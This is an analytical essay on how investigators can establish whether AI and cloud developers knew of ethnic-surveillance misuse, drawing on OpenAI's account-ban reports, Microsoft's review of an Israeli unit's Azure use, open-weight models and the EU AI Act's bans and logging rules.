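Usage logs are the best evidence of deployment, but they don't on their own prove that the developer knew about it, since a server can store a prompt that no employee ever reads. An investigator needs to know when the prompt arrived, whether an automatic filter flagged it, when a person read it and what that person did next. Licences and terms of service are much weaker evidence because they show which uses the developer prohibited but not whether it enforced the prohibition.

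### The Uyghur travel-warning proposal

OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, publishes reports on accounts it bans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (1 October 2025) describes a user "likely connected to a government entity" in China who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. OpenAI noted that the user had not defined this category.

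The proposed system needed no ethnicity classifier. Its Chinese title, which OpenAI printed, includes the term *guanzhu renyuan*, or "persons of concern", which the English translation leaves out. The term suggests that the police already had a watchlist. "Inflow" suggests a place where Uyghurs arrive, perhaps outside Xinjiang. CNN's report, republished by the Colorado television station KRDO, described a tool for analysing the movements of "the Uyghur minority and other 'high-risk' people". That would cover every Uyghur, while OpenAI's description covers only those whom the police also considered high-risk. Because "high-risk" was undefined, the category could grow to include every Uyghur, but the published evidence doesn't establish that it did.

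The prompt is strong evidence of the user's purpose, because the user put the targeted group in the title, but weak evidence of deployment. The user asked for a proposal, not for help building the system, and OpenAI could not confirm which technology the user had in mind or whether any government body had used it. The title is distinctive enough for investigators to search for it in procurement notices, where a match could lead them to a buyer and a supplier.

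OpenAI left out details that would help outsiders judge its own conduct. It did not disclose whether ChatGPT wrote the proposal, when the user asked for it, or how long the company took to notice. The timing matters because a ban after six months of similar requests, rather than the next day, would suggest that the monitoring had not worked.

OpenAI had a political interest in publicizing its bans of ChatGPT accounts. It presented them as part of its support for "democratic AI" and cited a policy submission it had made to the US government. It published neither the prompts nor the account data, so outsiders can't check the evidence. But it acknowledged that the evidence was limited, calling its cases a "limited snapshot" and writing that they were consistent with individuals using ChatGPT, not with large-scale adoption by institutions. The number of banned accounts therefore doesn't show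 how common police use is.

OpenAI retold the case less carefully eight months later. In October, it had described one user as "likely connected" to a government body. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), it wrote that "Chinese government entities" had asked for the proposal. It gave no new evidence for the change, so the October wording is safer to cite.

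The same June 2026 report also describes accounts that used the vocabulary of China's public security system and asked ChatGPT for the concept of an AI surveillance system. The system would collect "harmful" posts by the "key persons" on police blacklists, download videos for analysis and send risk notifications. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words on storing and managing data but gave no ideas for collecting it. This was still some help, since a surveillance system has to store what it collects. The company could not establish whom the operators worked for. Police vocabulary is weak evidence of that, because a contractor bidding for police work would use the same words.

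### Police use of language models in China

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains more direct evidence about Chinese police. The company had banned a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who mainly used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which were campaigns to harass and silence critics of the Communist Party. According to one report, 300 people worked on such operations in the user's province.

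According to these reports, the operators used AI to monitor and profile people and to translate and produce content. Teams in the province had experimented with the open-weight language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and with YOLOv8, a program that locates people and objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this.

OpenAI could check another of the user's claims. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to edit a status report, and the campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI then found in posts on several websites. Hardly anyone had seen the posts, and the most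 popular image on one site had 108 views. An outsider is unlikely to have known about such an obscure hashtag, so the user probably had access to the operation.

This makes the user a more credible source on the AI models, but it isn't separate evidence that the police used them. "Experimented" could also mean a few trials on one computer. The targets OpenAI identified were dissidents, activists and foreign politicians, so the reports don't show that the police used language models to single out Uyghurs. In the leaked minutes from Geedge Networks, researchers likewise only explored using such models to profile people. These documents are good evidence that Chinese security bodies and their suppliers want the technology, but they contain little information about how much of it works.

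### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 the British newspaper The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered by mass surveillance, on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The US digital rights group EFF identifies the unit as Unit 8200, which does military intelligence. Microsoft investigated the customer that year without opening its files. The case concerns a whole population's phone calls and not an ethnicity classifier, but a developer that hosts an AI model would face the same problem of investigating a customer without opening its files.

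According to Microsoft (2025), an earlier review had found no violation by the Israeli military of the company's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, because the newspaper had made "additional and precise allegations".

On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), he told employees that the reviewers had used only the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had found evidence supporting "elements of" the newspaper's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the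 Netherlands and of AI services.

Records of this kind can show which services a customer bought, in which country, and how much it used, but not whether a stored file is a phone call or whose call it is. Smith did not write that Microsoft had confirmed mass surveillance, but an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek made the stronger claim that the review "had determined" it. An investigator should cite the review as corroborating some of The Guardian's details and look elsewhere for proof of what the recordings contained. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* points out that nobody examined the data and that Microsoft's account does not mention staff departures at its Israeli office.

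Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources outside the company had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". A host that promises not to read its customers' files may therefore depend on leaks to learn what a customer is doing. The first review's reassuring result was weak evidence that the customer had followed the rules, because the relevant proof was in files that Microsoft had promised not to open.

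Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, reports that the lawyers' factual findings had not changed. Microsoft had given the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, the surveillance may have continued with another supplier after the cut-off.

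Microsoft also promised five changes, including closer review of national security contracts before signing and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026), a Guardian report, highlights another change, in how the company oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. Such employees may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell their employer. If investigators found an employee who knew, they would still have to ask whether anyone who could have cancelled the contract also knew.

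According to a footnote in Microsoft's account, the company gave the Israeli government emergency help in rescuing hostages in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and denying others. This is useful evidence about control because it shows that Microsoft could examine a government's requests individually, at least for a short time and for a limited service.

### When nobody but the deployer has the logs

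OpenAI could ban its users and Microsoft could disable subscriptions because the customers depended on the companies' servers. DeepSeek could do neither to a police bureau that had downloaded DeepSeek-R1. Only the bureau would have logs, so DeepSeek couldn't tell whether the model was translating traffic notices or profiling Uyghurs. DeepSeek-R1's licence doesn't restrict how the model is used. A licence that prohibited surveillance would give the developer grounds to sue if it found out, but the developer still couldn't switch off the copy.

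When a model is open-weight, investigators have to go back to the older methods. A tender or equipment list might name the model, and leaked files might contain the prompts or the model itself. An unchanged copy will have the same hash as the published model. Fine-tuning changes the hash, but the parameters usually stay close enough to the original for an expert to recognise the model's source. This evidence identifies the model but does not show that the developer knew who was using it.

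If an open-weight developer's engineers install the model for a police bureau, fine-tune it or answer the bureau's support questions, their emails and invoices are evidence of supply and knowledge, as they would be for a camera maker. Alibaba makes Qwen and once offered a cloud service that could detect Uyghur faces. The service's old programming guide shows that Alibaba understood this use of its technology, but not that the company helped the police with Qwen.

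An open-weight release also helps investigators, because they can test the model privately without the developer blocking their account or changing the model partway through. They can measure how often it refuses to label a face by ethnicity, and how much fine-tuning removes the refusals. If a few hours of fine-tuning are enough, the developer should have known that the safeguard would not stop a police contractor.

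### The EU AI Act

The European Union has banned some ethnicity classifiers. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of its AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, religious beliefs or certain other characteristics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists five conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply: someone sells the system, puts it into service or uses it; it is a biometric categorisation system; it categorises individuals; it does so from their biometric data; and it infers a sensitive characteristic.

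A Uyghur alarm would meet all five conditions if "race" includes being Uyghur. A vendor could object that Uyghurs are an ethnic group, and that EU data protection law, unlike this ban, refers to "racial or ethnic origin". That objection seems weak when the software classifies people by their facial features. The travel-warning proposal would probably fall outside the ban because it relied on bookings and police records, not biometric data.

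The exceptions are harder to interpret. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read literally, the second phrase might exempt a police force's Uyghur alarm. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Commission's guidelines treat that phrase as part of the exception for datasets. The law firm Freshfields reports that the exception applies only where strictly necessary, and gives the example of sorting medical images by skin or eye colour to make diagnoses more accurate. On this reading, police could sort a lawful collection of images by hair colour but could not label everybody who walks past a camera by race. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could still read the exception more broadly.

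The Act covers systems that are sold or used in the EU, or whose output is used there, but exempts those that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It would not stop a European company from selling an ethnicity classifier to police in China.

General-purpose systems can fall under the ban too. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission expects developers not to release any system that customers are "reasonably likely" to use for a banned purpose. Developers should also prohibit such uses in their terms and adopt safeguards against foreseeable misuse, even for general-purpose systems.

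In July 2026 EU lawmakers added a more detailed test of this kind to the Act, but only for non-consensual sexual images of real people and for child abuse material. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the test applies from 2 December 2026. A developer may not release a system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. According to an explanatory passage, developers who keep control of a system, for instance through a website, could be expected to follow and report misuse. Whether a correction is reasonable depends partly on whether the release was open-source. The same test could work for ethnicity classifiers, but lawmakers did not extend it to them.

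The EU AI Act's record-keeping rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include any biometric categorisation by sensitive attributes that the Act does not ban. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 19, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires developers to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", which excuses the developer of an open-weight model that somebody else runs. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

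These duties were to start in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. They will apply to older systems only if their designs change significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until then, a police force could lawfully run an older high-risk system without the logs the Act requires.

Six months is also very short for this kind of investigation. IPVM found Huawei's test report almost three years after the test. A log kept only for the legal minimum would have been gone for more than two years by then. China requires procurement records to be kept for at least 15 years.

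An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the logging duties would not have covered the user who asked for the Uyghur proposal. A customer who turns a general system into a high-risk one takes over the developer's legal duties for it. The original developer still has to cooperate and provide documentation, unless it "clearly specified" that customers must not adapt the system in this way. So a sentence in the terms of service may be enough to free the developer from this duty.

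The amendment gave investigators two other possible sources of evidence. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, can now order companies to keep documents when it examines products they built on their own models. An early order could prevent a loss like the deletion of Landasoft's data from Microsoft's cloud. The amendment also allows more developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check their systems for bias. They must record why this is necessary, may not pass the data on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. If a company subject to these rules says its Uyghur label was only for bias tests, as VisionLabs and NtechLab said of their ethnicity functions, investigators can ask to see the record.

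### Whether developers should keep records and cut off users

The best argument for a duty is that a hosted developer can foresee the misuse and stop it. OpenAI's October 2025 report proves that the company knew somebody wanted to track Uyghurs with AI, just as a patent filing can prove that a company had thought of recognising them. Other developers can read the report too. A hosted developer can close an account within minutes, whereas a chip maker cannot shut off a server that a reseller has already delivered. The developer may also be the only party outside the police with a record of what happened, which matters because most of the evidence about Landasoft and the Ürümqi database became public only through leaks.

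The main argument against a duty to keep chat logs is privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their politics. A Uyghur exile who asks a chatbot to translate a relative's detention notice would appear in the same logs as the officer who wants to track the family. The longer the developer keeps those logs, the more time a government has to demand them or a hacker has to steal them.

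Monitoring also catches innocent users. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people building tools to target an ethnic group. A filter that flags 90% of these accounts and one in 10,000 of the others would flag 900 accounts correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Many of the wrongly flagged accounts would belong to journalists, researchers and Uyghurs, who also write about Uyghurs and surveillance. If a reviewer needed half an hour for each account, the work would take about 5,500 hours, or three people roughly a year. A large developer can easily afford that, so cost is a good argument against monitoring only for small companies or much less accurate filters, but reviewers would still read about 10,000 innocent people's conversations.

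Developers can also use the general-purpose defence, much as hardware makers do. It is strong when the model did something trivial, such as helping with the Uyghur proposal, which the user could have written in a word processor. It is weaker when a developer fine-tunes a model on faces labelled by ethnicity. Refusing a request may achieve little if the customer has an alternative. ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi, and the Israeli ministry reportedly found another cloud provider.

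The last objection is accurate but doesn't justify doing nothing. A user who has to switch may lose time or end up with a worse model, and a cloud company that accepts data after a public scandal can't claim it had no warning. The privacy objection is stronger, but it mostly applies to keeping every conversation. A developer could delete ordinary conversations quickly, keep the records of accounts that a reviewer has confirmed as abusive, and let outsiders see them only under a court order or an equally strict procedure. Keeping those records for five years would be more useful than keeping them for six months. This approach, like most filters, would miss a police bureau that sends only bookings.

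Under this duty, a test for misuse should count against a developer mainly when it revealed a serious problem that the developer ignored. If every internal test and public report counted against the company that produced it, the safest legal strategy would be not to test or publish. In the United States, the duty would probably have to come from new legislation, since after *Cisco v. Doe* foreign victims have little chance of suing a supplier for aiding abuses.

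### Negligent or deceived

A developer was deceived if it took reasonable care and the customer got around its precautions, and negligent if it could have prevented the misuse with ordinary care. Banning the account is consistent with either, so investigators have to compare what the customer hid with what the developer could see at the time.

| Record | Suggests deception | Suggests negligence |
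|---|---|---|
| Account details | False identity with convincing documents | A police customer that nobody checked |
| Requests | Harmless-looking fragments or coded labels | Open requests to find Uyghurs, over months |
| Warnings | None before the misuse came to light | Alerts, staff complaints or letters that nobody answered |
| Response | Prompt closure, with the evidence preserved | Continued service, or deletion of the evidence |
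| Staff involvement | None beyond ordinary support | Engineers who helped to build the function |

A developer's responsibility for a fine-tuned model depends partly on what ordinary checks would have revealed. If a customer uploads faces in folders named "Uyghur" and "Han" and the developer accepts them without any check, the developer has been careless. If the customer instead names the folders "A" and "B" and falsely describes the project as a study of hairstyles, a developer that did ordinary checks has a good excuse, unless something else revealed the project's purpose, such as payment from a police contractor.

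A customer who hides their location has not necessarily deceived the developer about their purpose. OpenAI does not allow access from China, and the users in its June 2026 report used VPNs to hide their location, but they described their monitoring system in plain words. A developer can still be negligent in handling such requests, even if it was deceived about who was making them.

Microsoft's case is harder to classify. The company knew that its customer was a defence ministry, but it had promised not to look at the files, and its first review found no violation. To decide whether it was negligent, an investigator would need to know which details employees in Israel had, whether any of them raised concerns, and how much storage the sales staff expected the unit to need. Emails from before August 2025 would be much better evidence than anything Microsoft wrote after The Guardian's article,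 because by then the company knew what it was accused of missing.

Investigators should also judge a developer by what other careful companies were doing at the time, since a safeguard that is standard in 2026 may not have existed in 2023. They should be just as careful with missing logs, which prove nothing about a developer's intentions if it had always deleted conversations after 30 days. But if it shortened that period a week after receiving a warning about Uyghur surveillance, the change is evidence, and the developer should have to explain it.
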